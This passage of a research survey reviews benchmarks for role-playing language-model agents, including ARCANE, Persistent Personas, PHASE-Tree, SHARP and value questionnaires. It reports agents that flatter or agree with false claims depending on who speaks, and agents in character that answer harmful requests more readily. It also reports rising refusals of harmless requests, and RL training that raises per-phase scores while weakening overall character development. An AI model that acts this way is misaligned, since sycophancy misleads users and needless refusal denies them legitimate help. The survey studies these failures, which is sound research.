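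TimeChara also proposes Narrative-Experts, a method that splits the reasoning into steps. In Song and colleagues' reimplementation, the model first predicts the relevant chapter and whether the character is present in it. A second call then produces the reply, with both predictions in the prompt as hints. Presence matters because a character can miss an event that has already happened, as Inspector Lestrade did at Baker Street. The method adds no text from the story, so it depends on the model's recall of the plot, whereas ReverieMem's perspective-bounded memory supplies the facts and hides those the character shouldn't know.

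### A different answer at each stage of the story

Song and colleagues wanted to test behaviour as well as knowledge, because an agent could avoid every spoiler and still give eleven-year-old Harry the patience of his older self. Their benchmark, ARCANE, describes each character through several arcs. An arc follows one psychological dimension, such as a value or a relationship, and divides it into phases. Each phase has a range of chapters, a description of the character's state and the events that support that description. One of Harry's arcs runs from punitive justice in the first book to empathic forgiveness in the fifth.

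A language model builds the arcs by reading the novel chapter by chapter in two passes. One pass lists events that affect the character, and the other describes the character's state of mind. The model proposes arcs from each pass and merges the two sets. For the five test novels, human readers checked all 223 proposed arcs, and the researchers kept the 205 that at least two readers considered valid. The description of one rejected arc, about Fernand Mondego and Edmond Dantès in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, wrongly stated that the two men never meet directly.

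The benchmark gives the agent the same situation at every phase, with a different reference answer for each phase, consisting of an action and a short thought. In one situation, a former bully asks Harry for help ten years later. The early Harry should refuse, the middle one should hesitate and the late one should accept. In another, Anna Karenina watches two households quarrel over a strip of meadow at a harvest supper. At first she steps in and suggests that they share the strip until the elders can measure it. In the next phase she is hiding an attachment, so she lowers her eyes and offers only a mild compromise.

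Some situations come directly from the novel, some are new events in its world, and some take place in another world or era. The test set has 1,754 of these items for 25 characters. Song and colleagues compared six ways of informing the agent:

- the character's name and the current chapter number only
- summaries of the five most recent chapters
- six retrieved passages
- a version of CHARMAP, which combines the summaries with passages that match them
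- Narrative-Experts
- the character's arcs up to the current chapter

An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored each answer from 1 to 100 on its action, its reasoning, and whether the reference reasoning would lead to that action. It also scored the whole sequence of answers across the phases. The table shows the overall averages. The last two models are versions of Qwen3 that the researchers trained on other novels from the benchmark.

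| Model | Name and chapter | Narrative-Experts | Best of summaries, retrieval and CHARMAP | Arcs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.2 | 37.4 | 40.9 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.7 | 44.4 | 47.4 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.9 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.4 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| ARCANE-8B | 43.0 | 43.7 | 48.5 | 56.9 |
| ARCANE-32B | 49.9 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 60.4 |

The arcs ranked first for all six models. Narrative-Experts hardly helped, but this is weak evidence about its value against factual errors. Every prompt already stated the chapter, so half of its hint was redundant. The CHARMAP version of Narrative-Experts is also weaker than the original because it searches with all the summaries instead of the parts relevant to the question.

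The advantage of arcs depended heavily on the kind of situation. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, arcs beat the best alternative by only 0.5 points on scenes from the novel, but by 5.2 on new events in its world and 7.7 outside it. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary retrieval beat arcs by about 3 points on scenes from the novel. Retrieval can find the original scene if there is one, but in a situation the author never wrote, a description of the character's current state is more useful than old passages.

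Two further tests show which parts of an arc matter. When Qwen3-32B received another character's arcs under the right character's name, it did no better than with no arcs, so the content has to be correct. The experiments with MBTI types lacked this kind of check. In the second test, the researchers cut each arc down to its name and the label of the current phase, which reduced the text from 10,000 characters to about 300. The two models without special training, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored within 2.6 points of their results with the full arcs on every measure. For these models, the character's current phase apparently matters more than the evidence for it.

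### How far to trust the ARCANE scores

The main weakness is that the arcs in the prompt and the reference answers come from the same pipeline. An agent given the arcs has read the account of the character from which the answers were written, while an agent given retrieved passages has to form its own, so some of the gain must come from agreeing with one language model's interpretation of the novel. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a small blind study on Ron Weasley. Three readers found all 15 reference answers defensible. When they compared pairs of replies written with and without arcs, the version with arcs won 7 of the 11 pairs on which a majority agreed, but this sample is too small to be conclusive.

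The models' memory of famous novels does not seem to explain the result. On two less popular Victorian novels, *He Knew He Was Right* and *The Odd Women*, all six models again scored highest with arcs, by 3.8 to 12.5 points. Two role-playing models outside the main comparison scored slightly lower with arcs than with retrieval. CoSER's 70-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 with arcs and 42.0 with retrieval, and HER-32B scored 46.4 and 47.0. With arcs, both also scored below the general-purpose Qwen3-32B, which scored 50.1. Training on characters' lines does not necessarily teach a model to use a description of how those characters change.

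A model can also score high when its character barely changes. The researchers reversed sequences of answers, so that the last phase's answer was compared with the first phase's reference. ARCANE-32B's score for the whole sequence fell from 53.5 to 30.5, as it should. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell only from 54.5 to 48.2. Even with the arcs in its prompt, this strong model gave answers so similar across the story that their order made little difference.

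Training can sharpen the differences between a character's phases. ARCANE-32B learned from pairs of answers that both suited the character but belonged to neighbouring phases. Before this step, its Don Quixote used the same knightly phrases throughout. Afterwards, he dropped them when he repented, and told his family to come home and settle matters in peace. Song and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a numerical reward for good answers, and the overall score rose from 60.2 to 68.2. However, the reward covered one phase at a time, and two of three judges scored the resulting sequences 5.0 and 5.8 points lower than before. A model can therefore match the reference more closely in each phase while the character's development across phases becomes less convincing.

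### What happens over 100 rounds

In ARCANE, the agent answers only one question. Luz de Araujo and colleagues instead kept the character fixed and let the conversation continue. They tested seven models from four families, from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and Qwen3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, Michael Scott from *The Office* and the computer HAL 9000. The same models with no character served as the baseline.

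Each conversation had 102 rounds. In one kind, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In the other, the user made everyday requests drawn from a collection of real chats, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or help with a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers ran each conversation twice with the questions in a different order, so that harder questions near the end could not alone explain a decline.

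They then cut each conversation at ten points, from 0 rounds to the full 102, and added a test question as the user's next message. This procedure, which they call dialogue conditioning, lets them ask the agent the same questions at each point without generating a new long conversation for every question.

The tests included the Big Five interview from *InCharacter* and questions about the character's past and expertise. The researchers tested instruction following with general tasks and IFBench, which has requirements that a program can check, such as using four different conjunctions. They tested safety with XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python script. An LLM judge scored everything except IFBench and also rated the replies within the conversations.

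| Measure | During an interview | During everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, style and staying in character | Fell, but significantly only in the last rounds | Fell significantly from round 7 and never recovered |
| Big Five match with the character | Got worse | Got worse |
| Answers about the character's past and expertise | Got worse | Got worse |
| General tasks | Improved towards the baseline | Improved, then declined |
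| IFBench | Fluctuated without a trend | Declined, mostly not significantly |
| Refusals of harmful requests | Rose | Rose |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Rose | Fell |

The longest conversations took up 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, well within each model's limit, so the agents had not run out of context. The characters stayed coherent but became more like the ordinary assistant. The researchers extracted sets of words that distinguished a character's replies from the baseline's, such as "Gaston" with "fights", and found 41% fewer of these sets at the end than at the start.

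This explains why some scores improved. Agents in character were worse at general tasks than the baseline and more willing to answer harmful requests, and both gaps narrowed as the character faded. At the start, for instance, the agent playing the witch Mary Sibley gave vivid advice on staging a massacre for a television show, a harmless request. After 102 rounds, the same agent refused to help. A developer who looked only at refusals of harmful requests would see an improvement and miss the loss of character that users would notice.

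Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the character description at the top of the prompt loses influence as the conversation grows, and the model returns to its trained habits. The agent's own generic replies also stay in the conversation and may encourage more of the same. Length alone cannot explain the result, because everyday requests still weakened the role more than interview questions did in conversations with equal numbers of tokens. Interview questions keep prompting the model to answer as Gaston, but a request for a recipe gives it little reason to do so.

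Larger models declined less, but even the largest declined significantly. The models date from 2025 and most are fairly small, so the strongest models of late 2026 may stay in character for longer. The users' lines were also fixed in advance, whereas a real user might notice that Gaston has started to sound like an assistant and complain, which could bring him back into character. Few ordinary chats reach 102 rounds, but someone who asks a character for help with dinner could easily reach the decline seen at round 7.

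### Training an agent to stay consistent

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train this drift away. Their agents simulate ordinary people: a patient talking to a therapist, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a partner for casual conversation. Developers use such agents to train and test other systems, so a depressed patient who cheers up after a few kind words is of little use to them. The researchers measure consistency in three ways, each time with an LLM judge that answers yes or no:

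- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the agent's lines that fit its original description.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of its lines, after the first, that conflict with none of its earlier ones.
- Q&A consistency uses questions about the description, such as whether a patient likes crowds. After each turn, a model answers them from the conversation so far, and the score is the share of answers that match the description.

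An agent can consistently play a character other than the one it was assigned, so its scores on different consistency measures can differ sharply. In casual conversation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.99 on line-to-line consistency but only 0.62 on prompt-to-line consistency. Its lines almost never contradicted each other, but more than a third of them did not fit its assigned persona.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained the same model with multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which the model holds a whole conversation and receives a reward after each line. The reward was the prompt-to-line score. Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student, which would bring the model's earlier scores to roughly 0.98, 0.90 and 0.99. The abstract's figure of "over 55%" refers instead to the reduction in inconsistency. Scores stayed high in conversations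 of up to 60 turns.

This is good evidence that training can reduce drift in a small model, but weaker evidence that the simulated people became more realistic, because the researchers trained and evaluated the model on the same measure. They did ask people to rate ten conversations from the trained models, and report that the ratings supported the improvement.

### When a change is not an error

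The three measures count any departure from the starting point as a fault. Suppose a student gives an opinion in each of 20 lines and a teacher changes the student's mind after the tenth. Read strictly, each of the last ten lines conflicts with the first ten, so the line-to-line score is 9/19, or 0.47. A student who ignored the teacher would score higher, even if the change of mind was for a good reason. Abdulhai and colleagues admit that their method may penalise justified changes. In the therapy task, they define consistent behaviour as continuing to show the condition while the therapist offers help, so a patient who plausibly starts to recover would lose points.

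Tests of fixed traits have the same problem over story time. Suppose a character's agreeableness rises from 2 to 4 during a novel, and a test uses the average, 3, as the correct answer throughout. An agent that plays both stages perfectly is one point off each time, while an agent that plays a 3 from beginning to end gets a perfect score. If the test used a separate correct answer for each stage, the first agent would get the perfect score and the second would be one point off each time.

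Constancy is the right standard in some tests, including most of *Persistent Personas?*, since a shortbread recipe should not change Lestat's personality. But even there, the description used as the reference may not describe one fixed personality. Lestat's prompt describes him evolving from a selfish vampire into a more compassionate one, and Gaston's describes his arrogance leading to his downfall. Neither specifies which stage the agent should play. If Lestat sounds kinder in round 80, the agent could be drifting towards the assistant's personality or playing the later Lestat, and a score based on the whole description cannot distinguish the two.

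A test of a changing character therefore needs a reference for how and when the character should change. ARCANE takes this reference from the finished novel, while PHASE-Tree builds it as the story progresses.

### Keeping the character up to date

PHASE-Tree stores a character's state in four layers. The identity layer holds the name and gender, which never change, and a short backstory, which the system can add to but not otherwise change. The persona layer holds what changes slowly, such as personality, way of speaking, habits, job and relationships. The session layer records what the character has learned, promised or reconsidered in the current scene, and the moment layer records the current emotion and its strength from 1 to 10. The system can change one field without rewriting the others, so Chandler's job can change without altering his sense of humour.

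After each episode, a language model proposes changes to the persona layer, and fixed rules accept or reject them. Apart from an exception for fast-changing facts, a field f changes only if

episodes(f) ≥ E and major events(f) ≥ H and gap(f) ≥ C

where episodes(f) is the number of episodes with evidence for the change, major events(f) is the number of highly significant events among that evidence, and gap(f) is the number of episodes since the field last changed. For personality and way of speaking, E is 16, H is 6 and C is 16, so a change takes most of a television season. Habits need evidence from three episodes. A job or relationship can change after one major event or two moderate ones, provided that two episodes have passed since the last change.

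Tang and colleagues tested the system on six main characters each from *Friends*, *The Office*, *Star Trek* and *Harry Potter*. The agent, running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, produced the character's next line. GPT-4.1 scored the line from 1 to 5 for its fit with the character's profile at that time and, separately, for its fit with the scene. A third score measured how similar the line was in meaning to the original. The table shows the scores as parts of the system are added one by one.

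| What the agent received | Fit with character | Fit with scene | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 2.33 | 3.32 | 0.268 |
| Original profile | 2.45 | 2.77 | 0.244 |
| Profile rewritten by a language model | 2.99 | 3.47 | 0.275 |
| PHASE-Tree, never updated | 2.90 | 3.33 | 0.271 |
| PHASE-Tree, updated between episodes | 2.89 | 3.36 | 0.271 |
| Full PHASE-Tree, with session and moment | 3.00 | 3.70 | 0.314 |

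The abstract reports a 19.7% improvement in fit with the character over the best external text-based method. But a static profile rewritten by a language model scored 2.99, almost the same as the full system's 3.00. The larger gains were in fit with the scene and similarity to the original, and they appeared only with the session and moment layers.

Updating the character between episodes, which was meant to prevent Chandler's stale joke, barely changed the scores (−0.01, +0.03 and 0). These averages combine lines from early and late seasons, so they may hide a benefit in the late ones, where long-term updates should matter more. On the published averages, though, the system helps by summarising the current scene rather than by tracking years of growth.

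The updates themselves seem sound. Three annotators checked 152 changes that the rules had accepted and judged, by majority, that the evidence fully supported 78% and partly supported the rest. This check could not detect changes that the system missed, and such strict rules are more likely to miss changes than to accept unsupported ones. In *Les Misérables*, a bishop's mercy transforms Jean Valjean almost overnight. PHASE-Tree's instructions forbid a change of personality after a single dramatic episode, however significant, so the system would continue to portray him as a hardened convict for a long time. Tang and colleagues set the thresholds by hand to suit the usual pace of a story, and leave learning them from data to later work.

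Changes in a character from *Friends* or *Les Misérables* can be checked against later episodes or chapters. A companion character who talks to one user for a year has no such text, so any growth has to come from the conversation itself. ARCANE does not yet cover this case. Song and colleagues note that extending it to longer conversations would require new judgements about when a character should hold firm against a user and when the user has given the character a good reason to change.

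## Staged conversations that test interactive hallucination

An agent playing Harry Potter should speak differently to Ron Weasley and Draco Malfoy, but Kong, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *SHARP*, found that some agents also changed which facts they accepted depending on who was speaking to them. One Harry agreed with Ron, Hermione and Dumbledore that dark clouds are always white, but when Malfoy made the same claim, he answered that black clouds are dark. Harry also agreed with his three friends on a true claim, that monkeys can imitate, but told Malfoy that he didn't think so because they are just animals.

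Kong and colleagues use the term interactive hallucination for cases where a character shifts away from the facts, toward agreement or opposition, depending on who is speaking. It differs from an ordinary factual error, because an agent that told everyone that dark clouds are white would be wrong but consistent. It also differs from using knowledge from outside the character's world, as when Beethoven writes Python code, and from point-in-time errors. A single answer can reveal any of these other errors, but to detect interactive hallucination, researchers have to have at least two speakers make the same claim to the character.

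### How SHARP stages a conversation

Kong and colleagues took 472 true claims from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge. They made 481 false claims, such as "Lions are herbivores", by adding a negative, swapping a word for its opposite or mixing up categories. They chose facts that hold in almost any story, such as sea water being salty, so a fictional setting can't excuse a wrong answer.

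Another character then puts the claim to the protagonist in a fixed form, such as "I think the eggs are all square, do you agree?" Harry hears each claim from three characters he likes (Ron, Hermione and Dumbledore) and two he dislikes (Malfoy and Snape). The Chinese version adds a martial arts novel and a television comedy, each with two friends and two opponents.

GPT-3.5 classifies every reply as for, against or neutral. The researchers first remove the protagonist's name, although a reply such as "I'm not sure about that, Professor Snape" still reveals who asked. GPT-3.5's labels matched a human's in 94% of Chinese cases and 92% of English ones, but the human was a single student, and the replies they labeled came from a base model that was not playing a character. In-character replies can be harder to classify. When Malfoy told a model playing Harry that eggs are square, it answered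 that it thought they were all round. The published label for this reply is "neutral", even though it contradicts Malfoy.

### Two error rates and a fidelity score

The sycophancy rate is the share of false claims that the protagonist fails to reject, and the adversary rate is the share of true claims that the protagonist fails to accept. A neutral answer counts as a failure under both measures, so Harry's remark about round eggs counts as sycophancy toward Malfoy.

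Character relationship fidelity combines the two rates for each speaker:

friend: sycophancy rate − adversary rate

enemy: adversary rate − sycophancy rate

The final score is the average over all speakers. Suppose Harry has a sycophancy rate of 0.40 and an adversary rate of 0.10 with Ron, so Ron contributes 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. If the rates with Malfoy are 0.20 and 0.50, Malfoy contributes 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, and the average is 0.30.

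| How the character behaves | Score with one friend and one enemy | Score with three friends and two enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees with everybody | 0 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts everybody | 0 | −0.20 |
| Never takes a side | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees with friends and contradicts enemies | 1 | 1 |

A perfectly truthful character and a complete flatterer can therefore both score zero, and only the error rates distinguish them. The score also depends on the numbers of friends and enemies. With Harry's five speakers, a character who agrees with everybody scores 0.20 despite treating Ron and Malfoy the same.

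Kong and colleagues want agents to combine high fidelity with a low error rate, and their error rate leaves out neutral answers. Since fidelity consists of errors, an agent can achieve both only by being evasive, for example by telling Malfoy that it isn't sure whether fish live in water.

These definitions use the facts as the reference point. A second version uses the base model, the model before role-play training. A shift from the base model's answer toward agreement counts as sycophancy, and a shift toward disagreement counts as adversarial. This version isolates the effect of the training better, but its scores depend on how good the base model was. In the experiments with newly trained models, the two versions gave almost the same results, with correlations of at least 0.98.

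### What the agents did

The main test covered five open systems from 2023 and 2024, all based on models with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives percentages measured against the facts. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows the fidelity score an agent would get if it had the same overall rates but treated every speaker alike.

| Agent | Sycophancy | Adversary | Errors without neutral answers | Fidelity | Fidelity if the speaker made no difference |
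|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterGLM, Chinese | 21.0 | 23.6 | 18.3 | 3.5 | about 0 |
| ChatHaruhi, Chinese | 17.7 | 21.4 | 26.4 | 19.1 | about 0 |
| ChatHaruhi, English | 53.4 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 21.0 | 6.9 |
| Character-LLM, English | 40.5 | 67.2 | 13.3 | 6.5 | −5.3 |
| Neeko, English | 11.9 | 76.6 | 21.7 | 2.1 | −12.9 |
| Pygmalion, English | 75.9 | 59.9 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that ChatHaruhi captures relationships best and that Neeko does poorly, perhaps because it mixes many characters in one model. But Neeko scores 15 points above what it would get by treating everyone alike, slightly more than the English ChatHaruhi's 14. Neeko's Harry contradicts nearly everybody, and this lowers its score because Harry has more friends than enemies in the test. Pygmalion is the only agent that scores below the figure in the last column. It was trained on chats between a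 user and one character, which fits the researchers' suggestion that a model learns relationships from dialogue among several characters.

Pygmalion's sycophancy rate of 76% is also misleadingly high, because the agent was definitely wrong about only 13% of claims. More than four-fifths of its recorded errors were neutral answers, such as Harry saying he wasn't sure because he had never seen a square egg.

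Some of the published numbers conflict, so the ranking of the systems is uncertain. ChatHaruhi's adversary rate in English is 18.7% in the main results but 37.8% as the baseline for a later test. In Chinese, its error rate excluding neutral answers is higher than both of its other rates, which should be impossible because those rates count the same errors and others.

A direct comparison of friends and enemies is more convincing. Agents openly agreed with false claims more often when a friend made them, by 15.7 percentage points in Chinese and 8.7 in English. They openly rejected true claims more often when an enemy made them, by 12.9 points in Chinese and 14.3 in English. These figures exclude Pygmalion and the television comedy, and including both shrinks all four gaps to between 5 and 11 points. Interactive hallucination did occur in these systems, but the average effect was much smaller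 than one would expect from Harry's replies about clouds and monkeys.

### Model size, language and the number of characters

To find out what affects the scores, Kong and colleagues trained versions of Qwen1.5 with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters to play Hermione. They report that sycophancy and fidelity rise with model size while errors fall. This pattern held when they trained all of a model's parameters and used no retrieval. Between the smallest and largest models, sycophancy rose from 27.4% to 49.1% and fidelity from −3.2% to 6.9%. The pattern did not hold with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. Fidelity was 11.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model, rose to 12.3% at 7 billion, then fell to 10.2% at 14 billion.

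Even the first result may have little to do with relationships, because the larger model probably agreed more with everybody. If Hermione's questioners were also three friends and two enemies, the change in her overall error rates would have raised the score of an agent that treated everyone alike from −6.0% to 5.0%. This rise of 11 points is slightly more than the whole increase in fidelity.

The effect of language is just as unclear. Most of the base models were more sycophantic in English than in Chinese. The gap was largest for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, at 19.3% in English against 7.9% in Chinese, but the 4-billion-parameter version was slightly less sycophantic in English. Kong and colleagues attribute the overall difference to Chinese culture being stricter and Western culture more open. Different amounts of training text in each language could also explain it, as could GPT-3.5's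 translations of the claims.

Training a separate model for each character improved fidelity by 0.8 and 1.4 points in the two smaller fully trained models, but reduced it slightly in the largest. With LoRA, it reduced fidelity at every size, by up to 3.3 points. The benefit of storing fewer characters in one model, which the researchers recommend, therefore depends on the training method. Retrieving passages about the character raised fidelity from 11.0% to 17.4% in the smallest LoRA model, but by less than a point in the largest.

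### Does role-play training hide knowledge?

Kong and colleagues conclude that training a model to play characters hides its knowledge beneath style, but the error rates only partly support this. Not counting neutral answers, CharacterGLM and ChatHaruhi had error rates 10 to 20 percentage points higher than their base models. The three systems based on LLaMA (Pygmalion, Character-LLM and Neeko) had error rates 2 to 11 points lower than theirs, although the researchers mention Pygmalion as the only exception.

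The conversations are better evidence. Neeko's Harry agreed with Hermione that humans have never used fire, yet told Malfoy that they have used it for thousands of years for cooking, heating and lighting, so the knowledge was clearly still in the model. At other times, the agent seemed to disagree first and find a reason afterwards, as when it told Malfoy that nobody can use a quilt for sleeping because a quilt is a blanket and blankets are for warmth.

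In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for this hidden knowledge inside newer models using a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones based on a model's internal activity. Llama 3.3 70B played historical figures such as Darwin, and the probe scored false claims that the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". Training the model on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one. When challenged, the model defended the claims just 14% of the time, and it often backed down without leaving the role.

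A more intensive method, which also trains the model on the character's reflections about itself, moved the claims by 0.12 and raised the rate of defence to 62%. Ordinary role-play training therefore seems to leave most factual knowledge intact, as Kong and colleagues suspected, but more intensive training may begin to change it. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may detect how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true. They also didn't vary who was speaking to Darwin.

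Even if the model still has the knowledge, an instruction may not bring it out. Kong and colleagues told ChatHaruhi to rely on facts, avoid flattery and treat all characters equally, but its sycophancy rate rose from 53.4% to 59.4%. They also tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push it away from agreement. The steered Hermione stopped agreeing with Dumbledore that eggs are square, but she also denied that salt is a mineral.

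Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found the same side effect in Llama 3 8B without assigning it a fictional character. Steering nearly eliminated indiscriminate agreement on matters of taste, but it also reduced agreement with correct statements, such as "the Earth is round", by 20%. Someone who tests only false claims would miss this, because a model that contradicts everything gets a perfect score on them.

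SHARP's wording may also raise agreement overall. Every speaker begins with "I think", and *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models give in more to "I believe" than to "They believe". But the wording can't explain the gap between friends and enemies, because both use the same words.

### Relationships in HPD and SocialBench

SHARP tests relationships only through agreement about facts, whereas the Harry Potter Dialogue dataset (HPD) tests whether a whole reply suits the relationship between the characters. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Meet Harry Potter*, asked four fans to label Harry's relationships chapter by chapter, including his affection for each character on a scale from −10 to 10. Ron's score rises from 1 when they first meet to 7 by the second book, while Malfoy's falls from −2 in the first book to −6 in the fifth.

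In the fourth book, Harry and Ron quarrel over the Triwizard Tournament. When Hermione suggests a butterbeer with Ron, Harry should be reluctant, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered as if Harry and Ron were still close. SHARP can't detect this mistake because it treats Ron as a friend throughout. It also treats Snape as an enemy throughout, even though Harry eventually learns that Snape had been protecting him.

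Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 rank the replies of several systems in 149 test conversations, and human annotators corrected the rankings. With only an example and the dialogue so far, ChatGPT gave the reply that best fitted Harry's relationships in 32.9% of conversations. Adding the fans' notes raised this to 49.0%. The notes described the scene and the characters' attributes as well as their relationships, so the affection scores may account for only part of the gain. In a separate comparison, replies written or selected by people beat those of ChatGPT with notes in 73% of conversations.

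*SocialBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests behaviour in groups with 1,916 multiple-choice questions about conversations with an average of more than six characters. A cooperative character should choose to help or mediate, while a competitive one should refuse or compete. According to the abstract, agents that did well in individual tests did not necessarily do well in groups, and other agents in a group could change a character's behaviour. However, the questions are about a character's general attitude to groups, so an agent could answer all of them correctly and still treat Ron and Malfoy the same way.

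SocialBench is still in use, for example in *CRPO* (2026), a training method for role-playing agents. Its wrong answers were deliberately made more different from the right ones, so it may miss subtle failures. HPD catches more subtle failures but needs experts on each story. SHARP's questions work for any character with known friends and enemies, but they reduce a relationship to agreement and disagreement.

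### Newer tests of agreement

More recent studies test related behaviour in newer models, though they don't compare a character's friends with its enemies. Buchan told Llama 3 8B that it was a friend in a casual conversation and asked whether it agreed with various opinions. On seven topics, including whether cats are better than dogs, the model agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93%. The rate was 5% with no role and 2% in the role of an expert. The friend's prompt also asked for a "genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis", so the model may have been responding partly to that instruction. As a friend, it still rejected clearly false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, more than 94% of the time.

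In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) varied the character's personality instead. They gave 275 personas to 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters, then had a user state thousands of opinions and ask for agreement. In nine models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often, with correlations of up to 0.87. Yet on average, the same nine models agreed with the user less when given a persona than when given none. For example, on a scale where 1 means agreeing every time, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 as an ordinary assistant and averaged 0.05 across personas.

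Playing a role, then, does not necessarily make a model more sycophantic. A high sycophancy rate in SHARP may also come from a character's general agreeableness, so comparing friends with enemies is more useful than the rate itself. Shah and colleagues used prompts about contested opinions and classified the answers with a program that relied partly on keywords. Sycophancy about facts has received less attention, and *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* still described it as underexplored in October 2026.

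Games could provide more realistic tests because relationships develop during play. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (2026), a character starts with a favourability score of 20 toward the player and agrees to become a project partner once the score reaches 100. But *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a review of game characters, found no study that used data collected during play to update a character's relationship with a player.

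### Defect or good acting

Kong and colleagues argue that these shifts should not all count as errors, because they show that the model takes relationships into account. People often support their friends and oppose their enemies, and a game in which every character treated the player the same way would be dull. Other evaluations also reward attention to relationships. For instance, *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) gives its lowest relationship score to agents whose relationships change abruptly or ignore the other person's established stance.

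A model that plays a character faithfully may even have to say something false. In one HPD scene, a boy who often bullies Harry asks him whether he was talking to a snake. In the reference answer, Harry denies it to avoid trouble, but ChatGPT admitted it. A test of honesty would mark Harry's lie as a failure, even though the lie makes the reply convincing.

Harry has a reason to lie about the snake, but none to tell Ron that eggs are square. Close friends often contradict each other, and Hermione especially would be unlikely to accept such a claim. SHARP bases its expected pattern on general theories of social behaviour, without checking it against the books or readers' views of how Harry would answer. Its fidelity score therefore measures how strongly agreement depends on the relationship, not whether the character would behave that way.

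The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They warn of "foolish loyalty", in which a character misleads the user out of devotion to a friend, and they mention characters in Japanese fiction who are deliberately hostile to the people they like most. An agent that played such a character well would get a negative score.

A better standard would judge a character's manner separately from whether the character gets the facts right. Harry can be cold to Malfoy and still admit that fish live in water, or be kind to Ron while correcting him. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) similarly distinguishes praising a user from agreeing with a false claim. SHARP credits warmth or coldness only when it changes whether the character agrees.

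The distinction matters more when the speaker is a real person, because a user who tells a companion character that antibiotics cure flu may believe it, whereas someone pretending to be Ron knows that eggs aren't square. The user may also have chosen the relationship, as participants in *Beyond Her* (2026) did when they cast their characters as mentors, friends, challenging antagonists or romantic partners. If SHARP's pattern carries over to companions, the characters that users feel closest to would be the least likely to correct them.

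Studies of ordinary AI systems suggest that many users would not object. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers followed people for weeks and found that sycophantic AI made them feel good in the moment but did not increase their intellectual humility or their connection to people in their lives. Most chose it over more balanced systems because the conversation was easy and they felt understood.

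*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), however, found that frequent sycophancy in voice conversations affected how people experienced them but not how much their opinions changed. The model also argued for its own positions while remaining agreeable in manner. A companion could likewise stay affectionate while telling the user that antibiotics don't work against flu.

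## Tests of a character's values

In studies of role-play, "value alignment" can mean matching the character's values, which is value fidelity. In AI safety, it usually means keeping to the norms that the developer trained into the model, such as honesty and avoiding harm. The two conflict when a model plays Joffrey Baratheon, the boy king of George R. R. Martin's fantasy novels, who is cruel and craves adoration. When someone in a starving crowd throws filth at him, he threatens to have the man's head. A model that plays him as a ruler who pities the hungry keeps to its trained norms but fails at value fidelity. With a virtuous character such as Jean Valjean, the two rarely conflict, so a convincing performance doesn't show whether the model is following the character or its own training.

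### The Portrait Values Questionnaire and RVBench

Researchers usually describe a character's values with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, the source of PsyMem's ten value scores. A value is a broad goal, such as safety or independence, that guides a person's choices. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Someone who values independence will probably also value new experiences, while someone who wants to dominate others is unlikely to put much weight on caring for them. A later version of the theory divides the original ten values into 19.

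The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these 19 values with 57 items, three for each. Every item describes a person, and the respondent rates the likeness from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One item listed by Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, is "It is important to him never to annoy anyone", which measures a kind of conformity. An agent playing Joffrey should answer 1. The score for a value is

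score = average of its three ratings − average of all 57 ratings

Suppose the agent rates the three items on dominance 6, 6 and 5, and its average over the whole questionnaire is 3.5. Its dominance score is the mean of the three ratings minus that average, 5.67 − 3.5, or about 2.2. An agent that answers 6 to everything scores 0 on every value. The test subtracts the average because the theory is about priorities. Most people approve of both safety and freedom, but they differ on which they would give up first.

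RVBench, a 2025 benchmark with 25 characters, combines this questionnaire with dilemmas. Wang, Chen and Xiao, two of whom helped to create it, describe both parts in their survey. Value scoring compares characters by their questionnaire scores. Value ranking checks whether an agent's choices in dilemmas follow the order of its values. For example, an agent that puts loyalty to friends above success should turn down a promotion that requires betraying one. The dilemmas are a useful check on the questionnaire because a model's questionnaire answers predict its behaviour poorly.

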